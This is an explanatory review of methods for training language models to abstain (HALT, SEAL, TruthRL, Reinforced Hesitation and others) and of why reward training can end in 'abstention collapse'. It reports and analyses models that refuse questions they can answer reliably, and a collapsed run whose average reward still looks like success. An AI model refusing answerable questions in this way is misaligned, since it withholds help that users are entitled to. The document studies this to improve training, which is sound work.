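HALT helped most with biographies, where only 31% of the claims in this model's drafts were correct. In medicine, where 84% of the draft was correct, it did no better than random trimming. Random trimming is also a fairly strong baseline for chains of steps, because it cuts from the end, where steps are more likely to be wrong.

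HALT's advantage over standard fine-tuning depends on how completeness is measured. By the stricter measure, which covers everything a full answer needs, HALT's F1 was higher in 8 of the 16 combinations of model and domain, equal in 1 and lower in 7. When completeness covers only what the model could already get right, HALT's F1 was higher in 14 and equal in 2. HALT therefore makes models better at giving what they know without adding errors, but readers who want a complete answer may be no better off. It also did worse with some models, such as Gemma 2 9B, whose F1 for biographies by the stricter measure was 0.09 with HALT and 0.15 with standard fine-tuning.

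The most prominent result comes from a single Llama 3 70B model trained on an equal mix of the four domains with the most cautious setting. Its average correctness was 87%, compared with 51% for the same model after standard fine-tuning on the mix. Its completeness was 25%, meaning that its answers contained, on average, a quarter of what full answers would. The paper's abstract gives this figure as 53% of the standard model's completeness, which implies that the standard model's completeness was about 47%.

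Based on these averages, a rough estimate is that for every 100 facts or steps wanted, the standard model would give about 47 right and 45 wrong, while the HALT model would give about 25 right and 4 wrong. HALT therefore removed about 41 errors, but also about 22 correct items. That trade is worthwhile if an error does more than about half as much harm as a correct item does good. This is probably true in medicine, but someone looking for ideas to check might prefer the longer answer.

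The researchers also asked a language model to choose between answers from the pretrained Llama 3 70B and from a HALT version with the middle setting, on 578 prompts. The judge was GPT-5 according to the paper's text, but GPT-4o-mini according to the caption to the results. Excluding ties, it preferred HALT in 66.0% of the comparisons in biography, 45.4% in both mathematics and medicine, and 41.8% in code.

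The overall win rate was 50.8%, and the paper concludes that selective abstention does not significantly harm the model's general ability to follow instructions. The evidence is thin, because all the prompts came from the same four datasets and HALT lost more often than it won in every domain except biographies. The paper suggests that judges may penalize abstention when they value a complete answer. If so, preference training with such a judge could undo some of the effect of HALT training.

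### Marking doubtful steps instead of removing them

Some users, such as programmers who can repair a faulty line, would prefer to check the doubtful part themselves. For them, the researchers trained a variant of HALT that keeps the first wrong step and everything after it, but labels this part "Uncertain". They tested the variant with Llama 3 70B in mathematics, medicine and code. They left out biographies because a model could add an unlimited number of claims about a person and label them all uncertain.

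When the researchers ignored the labelled steps, correctness improved about as much as with ordinary HALT. When they counted those steps, completeness was close to that of a model trained on full answers. The labels therefore fell mostly on steps that were more likely to be wrong, though neither way of scoring the answers gave both gains at once.

Ordinary HALT removes the wrong steps from the training answers, while this variant trains the model to write them after a label. If the model omits the label or puts it too late, the reader sees errors without a warning.

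### SEAL: rejecting single tokens

HALT needs a capable grader and, for step-by-step answers, worked solutions, because the grader was much less accurate without them. *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a method that needs neither. SEAL leaves the reference answers unchanged and adjusts how strongly the model has to imitate each token.

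SEAL adds a special reject token to the model's vocabulary. In standard fine-tuning, all of the target probability at each position goes to the token in the reference answer. When the model would have predicted a different token, SEAL moves a share *a* of the target to the reject token:

a = τ × (1 − p(reference token) / p(most likely token))

Here τ, which Huang and colleagues set to 0.5, is an upper limit on the share. Suppose the reference gives Portugal as the artist's birthplace, but the model assigns "Spain" a probability of 0.6 and "Portugal" 0.15. Then *a* = 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375, so training pushes the model to assign "Portugal" a probability of 0.625 and the reject token 0.375. If "Portugal" had been the model's most likely token, *a* would have been zero.

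The loss at each position, which training tries to reduce, is

−(1 − a) log p(reference token) − a log p(reject)

The model could reduce this loss by rejecting too much, so training adds a penalty of −log(1 − p(reject)) wherever the model's most likely token is already correct. Removing this penalty lowered average accuracy on short questions for all three models tested.

With τ at 0.5, the reference token keeps at least half of the target, so SEAL still trains the model on facts it hasn't learned, but less strongly than standard fine-tuning. It also treats a difference in wording the same way as a missing fact. If the model was about to write "Portuguese sculptor" where the reference has "sculptor from Portugal", the tokens differ and part of the target goes to the reject token, even though the model had learned both facts.

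When the trained model answers a question, SEAL uses the reject token as a warning. The program keeps several candidate answers as it writes (eight for short answers, six for long ones) and chooses the one with the highest value of

log p(answer) − λ × average of log[1 / (1 − p(reject))]

where the average is over the answer's tokens and λ, set to 1, is the strength of the penalty. A token at which the reject probability is 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum behind the average, while one at 0.05 adds only 0.05. The idea of learning to reject tokens and then penalizing doubtful ones has an earlier form in Cao, Dong and colleagues (2023), *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization*, where it steers summaries away from content that the source document doesn't support.

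In the main experiments, SEAL never outputs the reject token. It moves the model from doubtful wording towards less doubtful alternatives, so the answer may avoid a false claim without indicating that something is missing. HALT's training answers, by contrast, explicitly show the model how to leave things out and when to stop.

Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Mistral Nemo 12B on questions written from Wikipedia, about 40% of them on facts or topics they classed as unknown to the model. On biographies, standard fine-tuning lowered Llama's FActScore, a measure of correctness, from 33.1 to 25.0, while fine-tuning with SEAL lowered it only to 29.8. The pattern was similar for the other two models and on LongFact, a second test of long answers. SEAL always beat standard fine-tuning, but on both long-form tests it offset only part of the loss from training on unknown facts,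 and the original models still scored highest. SEAL did better on short questions, where Llama with SEAL beat the original Llama on three of the four tests and Mistral 7B beat its original on two, though Mistral Nemo stayed below its original on all four.

Llama's biographies also contained fewer correct claims after training. The original model averaged 29.3 per biography, compared with 13.9 after standard fine-tuning and 17.7 with SEAL. Unlike HALT, SEAL improved both correctness and the number of correct claims relative to standard fine-tuning.

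SEAL's training helped Llama more than Mistral Nemo. Training alone raised Llama's FActScore from 25.0 to 27.4, and the decoding rule added another 2.4 points. For Mistral Nemo, training alone raised the score only from 28.1 to 28.2, and nearly all of the small improvement came from the decoding rule. The decoding rule also slows generation, because the program has to follow several candidates at once. HALT does not add this delay.

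The reject token's probability seems to reflect what the model knows. In a test on 500 short questions, the probability was below 0.1 for 75% of the questions the model knew, and the token was among the three most likely for 78% of the questions the model didn't know. Huang and colleagues used this to build a version that, whenever the model writes the reject token, discards everything written so far and replaces it with "I am not sure". This version answered more of the known questions correctly than R-Tuning and refused more of the unknown ones. But it makes answers all-or-nothing again. In a biography of the artist, a reject token in the claim about the prize would also erase her profession and birthplace.

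### Newer methods and an unresolved comparison

CURE, a method from *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), lets developers choose the threshold after training. The model learns to break its reasoning into claims and give each one a confidence between 0 and 1. Further training brings these numbers closer to how often the claims are right, and a selection step then uses them to decide which claims go into the answer. In the artist example, a developer could drop the claim about Paris by raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, without training another model. Cheng and colleagues had tried a simpler control for whole questions, training the model to refuse more or less often depending on the confidence level stated in the prompt.

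When a model trained to abstain on whole questions scores better, it may have become better at judging what it knows, or better at answering. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) attributes most of the apparent advantage of abstention training to better answering.

*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark in which models can use both retrieved documents and their own knowledge, offers a third possibility, that training only makes models abstain more. Of the three fine-tuned models tested, the 7-billion-parameter version of Trust-Align raised correct abstentions from 57.0% to 89.7%, but it attempted only 42.7% of the answerable questions. When the researchers gave the prompt template from another model, Abstain-R1, to its base model, which had not been trained to abstain, correct abstentions reached 75.7% and the model still attempted 75.9% of the answerable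 questions. Part of the apparent effect of training therefore came from the prompt.

These findings concern whole questions, so they may not apply to HALT, which also differs from the other methods in training models on their own corrected drafts. But HALT's baselines do not rule out the same explanations. The random trimming baseline shows that choosing what to cut can matter, especially in biographies, but it does not use the model's confidence. A harder test would take a model with standard fine-tuning, remove its least confident claims until its answers were as complete as HALT's, and compare the correctness of the remaining claims with HALT's.

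## Which rewards make it pay to say "I don't know"?

Edited training answers show a model what to leave out. In reinforcement learning, the developer instead sets the rewards for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer, and these three rewards determine the threshold in Chow's rule.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns a, and a wrong answer earns −L. A model with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

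p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L

by answering. This is more than a when

p > (a + L)/(1 + L)

If abstaining earns nothing, the threshold for a penalty of L is L/(1 + L). Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 therefore give thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, as in the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. If each claim about the artist is scored this way with a penalty of 1, the model does better on average by stating that she studied in Paris (probability 0.7) and leaving out the prize (0.4). With a penalty of 3, it does better by leaving out Paris too. With a penalty of 9, stating her birthplace (exactly 0.9) earns the same on average as leaving it out.

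Adding the same amount to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses 1 − τ for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −τ for an error, which puts the threshold at τ. Other researchers fix the error penalty at 1 and vary the abstention reward a, which puts the threshold at (1 + a)/2. An abstention reward of 0.5 with a penalty of 1 sets the same threshold, 0.75, as an abstention reward of 0 with a penalty of 3. All of these schemes favor answering when p is above the threshold, but they don't guarantee that the model can estimate p accurately.

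If an abstention earns as little as an error (a = −L), the threshold is zero, as in binary grading. If it earns as much as a correct answer (a = 1), the threshold is 1, and an answer with any doubt about it earns less on average than "I don't know". Binary RAR, a reward for long answers that punishes only contradicted claims, has this property. Such a model keeps answering because a second term in the training objective pulls it towards the original model. This term subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones.

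How well this protects answers depends on β. If the model can only choose between answering as before and abstaining, the best compromise multiplies its original odds of abstaining by

e^((a − V)/β)

where V is the average reward for answering. Take a = 1, L = 1 and a model that originally abstained 2% of the time. With β at 0.1, it would still answer more often than not whenever p is above about 0.8. With β at 0.001, the value in the TruthRL experiments described below, p would have to be above 0.998.

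### Separating an abstention from an error

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, compared a ternary reward (1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention, −1 for an error) with a binary one that gives −1 to both abstentions and errors. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions that supplies up to 50 web pages per question. They tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. They prompted the models to put their final answer in a marked box and to write "I don't know" there if uncertain. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, compared the answers with reference answers.

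The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers with a positive result more likely. In a group with one abstention and one wrong answer, the binary reward gives both −1, so neither becomes more likely. The ternary reward gives the abstention 0 and the wrong answer −1, so the abstention becomes more likely.

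When a group also contains correct answers, an abstention scores above the group's average exactly when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. A group with an abstention, one correct answer and six wrong ones therefore encourages abstention, although Wei and colleagues describe every group with an abstention and at least one correct answer as discouraging it. *TIAR* (2026) derives the same cut-off, a fixed threshold of 0.5 on the model's success rate, and proposes an abstention reward that changes with the question's difficulty.

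The table shows averages over the four question sets for two settings. Compared with the binary reward, the ternary reward reduced the number of correct answers by the smallest percentage in one setting and the largest in the other.

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with documents, original | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Same, binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
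| Same, ternary reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B without documents, original | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Same, binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Same, ternary reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Per 100 questions, Llama made about 29 fewer errors with the ternary reward than with the binary reward, but it also gave about 8 fewer correct answers. Qwen without documents made 58 fewer errors but gave 10 fewer correct answers, a drop of more than a third from binary training. It also gave fewer correct answers than the original model.

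Wei and colleagues say that TruthRL lets models abstain only when they lack knowledge, a claim that is hard to reconcile with those losses. They cite a set of difficult questions on which Llama abstained 84.5% of the time and answered the rest incorrectly, while other methods made far more errors. But they chose questions that almost no method answered correctly, so the model had hardly any correct answers to withhold.

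TruthRL's main score, correct answers minus wrong ones, is also its training reward, which gives it an advantage over methods with other goals. A model that always abstained would score zero, but on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, TruthRL scored slightly below that in all four combinations of model and setting.

The researchers tried to improve the reward by checking in advance what the model knew. They sampled 256 answers to each training question, and if none was correct, they gave abstentions on that question a reward of 1. This helped the binary reward but lowered the ternary model's average score from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute this to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changes during training.

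Preference training on similar labels also did worse. DPO trained Llama to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer on the questions it never got right, but 51.1% of its answers were still wrong on average. Repeating DPO with fresh comparisons reduced this to 31.7% after three rounds, but a fourth round raised it to 42.8%.

The threshold applies to the probability that the grader accepts an answer, which may be lower than the probability that the answer is right. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge with a simple rule-based check, Llama abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got none of the rest right.

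### Raising the penalty for errors

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) present a method called Reinforced Hesitation. They keep the abstention reward at 0 and train a separate model for each penalty. A program counts a response as an abstention when the answer field contains "I don't know" or, in multiple-choice tests, when the model picks an added option with those words. It compares other answers with the reference. This takes less computation than using a judge but is cruder. On competition mathematics, between 10% and 21% of the answers the program marked wrong differed from the reference only in notation.

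The first experiment trained Qwen3 1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty for wrong answers, the model solved 84% and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it solved 77.5% and abstained on 19.5%, mostly the harder puzzles. With a penalty of 10, its abstention rate on the easy puzzles reached 97% partway through training, then fell to about 10%. With a penalty of 20, it eventually abstained on everything, a failure known as abstention collapse.

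The results were more gradual for Qwen3.5 4B on the two hardest levels of the MATH benchmark. The last column shows how often the model trained without a penalty solved the problems on which each model abstained in at least half of 16 attempts.

| Penalty | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Unpenalised model's accuracy on withheld problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | – |
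| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 41.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 54.8% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 75.2% |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half the errors and lowered the share of correct answers by less than one percentage point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed another 2.5 points of errors but reduced correct answers by 19 points. The model tended to abstain on problems it was less likely to solve. If it had abstained at random, the average success rate on the withheld problems would have been 88.5%. Each figure in the last column is also below the threshold in its row, so abstaining on those problems was, on average, the right choice at that penalty.

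An average can still hide over-abstention on individual problems. Mohamadi and colleagues list five puzzles on which the model with a penalty of 10 abstained unusually often. The unpenalised model solved three of them on at least 98% of attempts, well above the 91% threshold, yet the penalised model abstained on them 69% to 78% of the time. The penalised model always abstained on the other two, which the unpenalised model solved 86% and 88% of the time. Abstaining on those two is consistent with Chow's rule, since both figures are below the threshold.

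High penalties reduce the number of questions a model answers much more when the model knows less. On MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, Qwen3 1.7B was right half the time without a penalty. With a penalty of 1, it answered 54% of the questions and got 59% of those right. With a penalty of 5, it answered only 7% and got 87% of those right. With a penalty of 10, it answered fewer than 1%.

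Training a separate Reinforced Hesitation model for each penalty is expensive, so the researchers compared the method with RLCR, which trains one model to state its confidence. RLCR's reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. A developer can then withhold answers whose stated confidence is below any chosen threshold. On MATH, the two methods scored within two points of each other for penalties of 0 and 1. With a penalty of 10, their error rates were similar (2.6% for RLCR and 2.8% for Reinforced Hesitation), but RLCR answered only 42.7% of questions correctly, compared with 62.9% for Reinforced Hesitation. Many of RLCR's correct answers were withheld because their stated confidence was below 0.91, the threshold for that penalty.

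They also trained a single model with the penalty stated in its prompt, but changing the penalty moved its abstention rate by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models. Moon cites another experiment in which reinforcement learning left a model's decisions insensitive to a threshold stated in the prompt.

### Passing a question on

When one model abstains, the question can go to a less cautious one. Mohamadi and colleagues start with the model with the highest penalty and accept its answer if it gives one. If it abstains, they try the model with the next-highest penalty, and so on. On MATH, the four models with penalties of 10, 5, 2 and 1 together solved 88.5% of the problems, the same share as the unpenalised model alone, but got 6.9% wrong instead of 11.4%. They needed an average of 1.53 attempts per problem.

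Adding the unpenalised model at the end raised correct answers to 90.0% but also raised errors to 10.0%. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the unpenalised model got 91.1% correct but took about ten times as many attempts.

Asking the same model again also works. On the logic puzzles, the model with a penalty of 1 went from 77.5% to 92.5% correct when it could try each puzzle up to 64 times, stopping at its first answer. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and errors rose from about 3% to 7%. The model could solve most of the puzzles it had abstained on. In 59% of a sample of 44 abstentions, it gave time or effort as the reason, with remarks such as "This is taking too long." An abstention on a reasoning problem may only mean that one attempt stalled, which is different from not knowing a fact such as someone's birthday.

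### Changing the payment for abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the reward at 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They trained Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B on MedMCQA, with "I Don't Know" as a fifth option. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
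|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Much of this follows from the formula. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so even a model that knew nothing would gain nothing by abstaining for a reward of −0.5. Before training, Granite was right on 46.8% of the questions, and its abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% once the threshold passed that figure. Qwen started at 67.5%, above every threshold in the table, and answered most questions in every case. With only about 100 test questions, differences of a few points may be chance, but Granite's jump is far too large for that.

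A model should compare the threshold with its chance of being right on each question, but training can lead it to use its average chance for every question. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), Qwen2.5 1.5B was right on about 70% of the school arithmetic problems it answered, so the break-even penalty for a wrong answer across the whole set was 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. The model kept answering when the penalty was lower than this. At four times the break-even penalty, it abstained on at least 99% of problems, including those that the original model had solved in all eight attempts.

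Jha and colleagues had the opposite problem on MATH, where the model has to write its own answer. Granite abstained on only 0.03% of problems when the prompt allowed it. With eight sampled answers per problem, roughly one problem in 400 would include an abstention, so training had almost no abstentions to reward. Reinforcement learning alone raised Granite's accuracy from 46% to 66%, but the model still never abstained.

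To get abstentions, the researchers first fine-tuned Granite on answers of which a random 30% were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the model was right on 35% of the problems, wrong on 26% and abstained on 39%. The paper reports that this halved the errors and lowered accuracy by about 10 points compared with the untrained model. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, though, correct answers fell by 31 points and errors by 8, which is worthwhile only if an error does nearly four times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

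Fine-tuning the model to refuse questions it had got wrong, as in R-Tuning, led to worse results than fine-tuning it on random refusals, though it should have given a better start. After reinforcement learning with the same reward, the model got 21% correct and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the number of refusals, since the model already abstained about 60% of the time before reinforcement learning.

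On MATH, the model abstains by writing "I Don't Know" in the box for its final answer. In one published example, it works through a problem and boxes 3/8, when the correct answer is 1/2. It then writes that it is unsure and adds a second box with "I Don't Know". The paper presents this as a successful abstention, although the reader has already seen the wrong answer and the argument for it.

### Whether there is a best penalty

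Wei and colleagues also varied the abstention reward for Llama on CRAG. A reward of −0.5 led to 57.7% correct answers and 26.9% wrong ones; a reward of 0 led to 56.6% and 19.4%; and a reward of 0.5 led to 50.5% and 15.8%. They conclude that 0 is best because it gives the highest score for correct answers minus errors. But that score weights errors and correct answers equally. If errors counted three times as much, the three scores would be −23.0, −1.6 and 3.1, and only the model trained with 0.5 would do better than always abstaining. This matches the formula, in which a reward of 0.5 sets the same threshold as a penalty of 3.

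*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* found that changing the abstention reward gave much less control over the same method, TruthRL. Models trained with a reward of −1 for abstaining answered nearly everything. At −0.9, the share of questions they answered dropped abruptly, and it did not decline steadily as the reward rose further to 0.

A likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, this makes the push towards abstaining equally strong whether an abstention earns 0.1 or 1 more than an error. The size of the reward then matters only in groups that also contain a correct answer. Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant without this division, which may be one reason their penalties had more gradual effects on MATH.

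All three groups tested the rewards 1, 0 and −1, so their results at a threshold of 0.5 are directly comparable. The third column shows accuracy when the model nearly always answers, either before training (for Granite and Qwen3 4B) or after training with no incentive to abstain.

| Model | Questions | Correct if nearly always answering | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | MATH | 88.5% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
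| Qwen3 1.7B | Logic puzzles | 84% | 77.5% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | MedMCQA | 67.5% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CRAG, with documents | 60.3% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | MedMCQA | 50.1% | 31.9% | 21.9% | 46.2% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | MedMCQA | 46.8% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% |

Under the same reward, abstention ranged from 6% to 78%, and less accurate models generally abstained more. In five of the six cases, the trained model scored higher under this reward than it would have by nearly always answering. The exception is Qwen3 4B, which scored about 29 points per 100 questions instead of 35, although the small test set makes this uncertain.

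In these papers, rewarding abstentions more, or penalising errors more, reduces both errors and correct answers. Jha and colleagues favour abstention rewards between about −0.25 and 0.3, which set the same thresholds as error penalties from 0.6 to 1.9 when abstentions score 0. Wei and colleagues chose an abstention reward of 0, which is within Jha and colleagues' range. Mohamadi and colleagues recommend no single value and use penalties up to 10, because they judge each model by how harmful errors would be where it will be used.

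The best reward for abstaining also depends on whether the question is answerable. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards abstention on questions that lack necessary information and penalises it on answerable ones. Without that penalty, the model refused many answerable questions and its accuracy on them dropped sharply. With a penalty of 1, the model was more accurate and refused fewer answerable questions than with a penalty of 0.5, and it still did well on the unanswerable ones. This approach requires training data that marks which questions are answerable.

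## Why can training with an abstention reward end in constant refusal?

Under Chow's rule, a model penalized heavily for errors should still answer the questions it is almost certain about. Training can instead end in abstention collapse, as it did for Qwen3 1.7B on the logic puzzles and Granite 3.3 2B on medical questions.

### How wrong answers start the collapse

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO and the same ternary reward as TruthRL on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Early in training, abstentions rose quickly and correct answers became rarer. This early drop in accuracy occurred at all three batch sizes they tried (64, 128 and 256), and with the smallest batches the model soon abstained on every question.

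To find the cause, they sampled eight responses to each question from Llama and from Qwen2.5 7B. GRPO compares responses within a group, so only groups that mix abstentions with answers directly change how often a model abstains. The most common type of mixed group contained wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answer, and every group of that type makes abstaining more likely. Lowering the reward for abstaining doesn't slow this down, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes the push toward abstaining equally strong however slightly that reward exceeds the reward for an error.

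As the model abstains more often, more groups contain only abstentions. All eight rewards in such a group are equal, so the group has no effect on the model. If the model answers one time in 1,000, about 99.2% of its groups contain only abstentions, so it can rarely learn that an answer would have earned a higher reward.

This explains how training comes to favor abstaining early on. But groups for questions that the model gets right nearly every time contain few errors, so it doesn't explain why the model would stop answering those. It also leaves out the KL term, which should pull the model back towards its original tendency to answer.

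### Why the pull towards the original model fades

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, offer a mathematical explanation for both. Suppose a model answers a question with probability q and otherwise abstains. Training changes q through its log-odds, v = log(q/(1 − q)). With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −L for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, a small increase in v changes the average reward at the rate

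q(1 − q) × [p(1 + L) − L]

where p is the probability that an answer is right. The expression in square brackets is the average reward for answering, so it is positive exactly when p is above Chow's threshold, L/(1 + L). The KL term adds

−β × q(1 − q) × (v − v₀)

which pulls v back towards its original value, v₀.

Both expressions contain q(1 − q), which shrinks towards zero as the model stops answering. Suppose a model originally answered 88% of the time and now answers one time in 10,000. The distance between v and v₀ is now about 11, but q(1 − q) is only 0.0001. With β at 0.001, the pull back towards answering is about 0.000001. The reward's push towards answering is also tiny, about 0.00007 for a question with p at 0.95 and a penalty of 4.5.

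The KL term doesn't penalize constant refusal much either. For this model, abstaining every time has a KL divergence of log(1/0.12), or about 2.1, which becomes a penalty of 0.002 points after multiplication by β. Avoiding a single error increases the reward by far more. RLHF normally measures the divergence from the new model to the original. If developers measured it in the opposite direction, the penalty would grow without limit as q approached zero, and the model would keep answering at a rate roughly proportional to β.

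### How hard questions silence easy ones

If each question had its own log-odds, the fading would do little lasting harm. The reward pushes v up for questions with p above the threshold and down for the others. With a small β, the model would eventually choose wrongly only on questions very close to the threshold.

A language model doesn't store a separate decision for each question, though. It uses the same weights to turn its internal signs of confidence into a choice between answering and abstaining. Che and colleagues call this mechanism a readout, and their basic version is

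v = baseline + weight × confidence signal

where the signal is always between 0 and 1. All questions share the baseline and the weight.

Suppose the penalty is 4.5, which puts the threshold at about 0.82. The model trains on 80 hard questions, each with p = 0.25, and 20 easy ones, each with p = 0.95. Answering a hard question loses 3.125 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.725, so answering all 100 loses an expected total of 235.5 points. If the model starts out answering hard and easy questions about equally often, training lowers the shared baseline, so the model answers the easy questions less often too. Changing the weight could separate the two kinds of question, but updates to the weight also shrink with q(1 − q). Che and colleagues show that the weight then grows only with the logarithm of training time.

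Collapse in this analysis requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The questions share a readout whose confidence signal is bounded.
- Abstaining is an action that the model can take during training.

The first condition fits the earlier results for Qwen2.5 1.5B, which collapsed on arithmetic when the penalty was well above the break-even value but not when it was below. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, Llama was right on about 41% of the questions it attempted before training, below the threshold of 50%. The condition is common. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that uses the same ternary scoring, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero when it launched in 2025.

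A model can meet the first condition without collapsing. Qwen3.5 4B narrowly met it on MATH with a penalty of 10, but answered about two thirds of the problems.

### Why the average reward still improves

In the example with 100 questions, the model starts out losing an average of 2.355 points per question. Abstaining on everything scores 0, and the best policy, which answers only the easy questions, scores 0.145. A model that collapses into constant refusal therefore achieves 94% of the possible improvement, and its reward curve looks like that of a successful run.

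Che and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the average reward rises towards zero and the remaining gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, so doubling the training time about halves the gap. A developer who watches only the average reward would miss the collapse into constant refusal, but could detect it by separately measuring coverage on questions the model used to answer well.

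The collapse can reverse with enough training. The weight on the confidence signal keeps changing slowly, and eventually the few questions the model still answers are mostly easy ones. Answering then earns points on average, so training starts to encourage it. But the time this takes grows exponentially with the weight the model has to reach, so a training run may end long before then.

### How group normalisation changes the penalty

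GRPO's division by the standard deviation also changes the threshold once answers become rare. Take a group of eight responses with seven abstentions, which earn 0, and one answer, which earns r. The mean reward is r/8 and the standard deviation is |r|√7/8, so the answer's advantage (the normalised score that determines the update) is

(r − r/8) / (|r|√7/8) = √7 × r/|r|

This is +√7, or about 2.65, if the answer is right, and −√7 if it is wrong. The size of r cancels out, so an error has the same effect whether it costs 1 point or 20. On average, the advantage of answering is

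p√7 − (1 − p)√7 = √7(2p − 1)

which is positive when p is above 0.5. Whatever penalty the developer chose, the threshold in these groups is 0.5.

Suppose the model is asked where the artist from the first section studied, and its answer, Paris, has a 70% chance of being right. With a penalty of 4.5 for a wrong answer, answering loses 0.65 points on average, so the model should abstain. However, in groups where only one response gives an answer and the rest abstain, GRPO gives that answer an average advantage of about +1.06, which makes answering more likely. When answers are more common, the normalised updates keep the original threshold and make answering less likely. The two effects balance when the model answers very roughly one time in eight. The group size therefore determines how often the model abstains on questions where p, its chance of being right, is between 0.5 and 0.82.

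Che and colleagues checked the formula by listing every possible outcome of a group, with penalties of 1, 2, 4.5 and 9, and the results matched it to three decimal places. They also trained a four-parameter readout on top of a frozen language model, and the size of the penalty made no difference when answers were rare. When they increased the group size from 64 to 256, the point at which the behaviour changed moved by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4. They did not test this effect by training a whole language model.

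Some developers discard groups whose rewards are all equal and sample replacements, so that every update contains useful comparisons. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't prevent collapse. Each update becomes larger but needs more samples, and the average effect of the reward per sample stays the same.

### Collapse in trained models

In the main experiments, the researchers trained all the weights of Qwen2.5 1.5B on short factual questions, with a penalty of 4.5. Before training, the model answered about four fifths of these questions correctly on 15% to 35% of attempts, and the rest on at least 90%. Its first token had to be one of two symbols, for answering or refusing, so the researchers could read the exact probability of answering. They used a version of reinforcement learning that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so group normalisation can't have caused the results.

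They then tracked 500 other questions that the model could answer reliably. In all three runs, the median probability of answering them was 1.000 before training, at most 0.008 after ten updates, and at most 0.00002 after 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

A control removed the reward's effect on the hard questions but kept the KL term and the same random choices. In all three paired runs, the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that training on the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward's gradient (the size of its push on the weights) was zero on a test batch, compared with 108 in the control, and the KL term's gradient was below 0.0000000002.

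A single run with Qwen2.5 7B also collapsed within ten updates, although this model was more cautious from the start and answered only 51% of the questions it was able to answer when it had the option to abstain. After the collapse, its median probability of answering stayed near one in 10,000 for about 6,000 updates, then returned to 1.0 sometime between updates 6,310 and 7,943. The mean was only 0.65 after this recovery, so the model still withheld many answers it could have given. The puzzle-solving model with a penalty of 10 may have gone through a shorter version of this, since its abstentions on easy puzzles also rose and then fell.

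Both models come from one family, and the researchers chose the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose points. The first-token decision is artificial, because a model normally refuses in its own words, sometimes after it has started to reason. The proofs don't fully cover ordinary language models, which use the same weights to decide whether to answer and to write the answer. The experiments show that collapse can occur in these models, but not how often it would occur in typical training.

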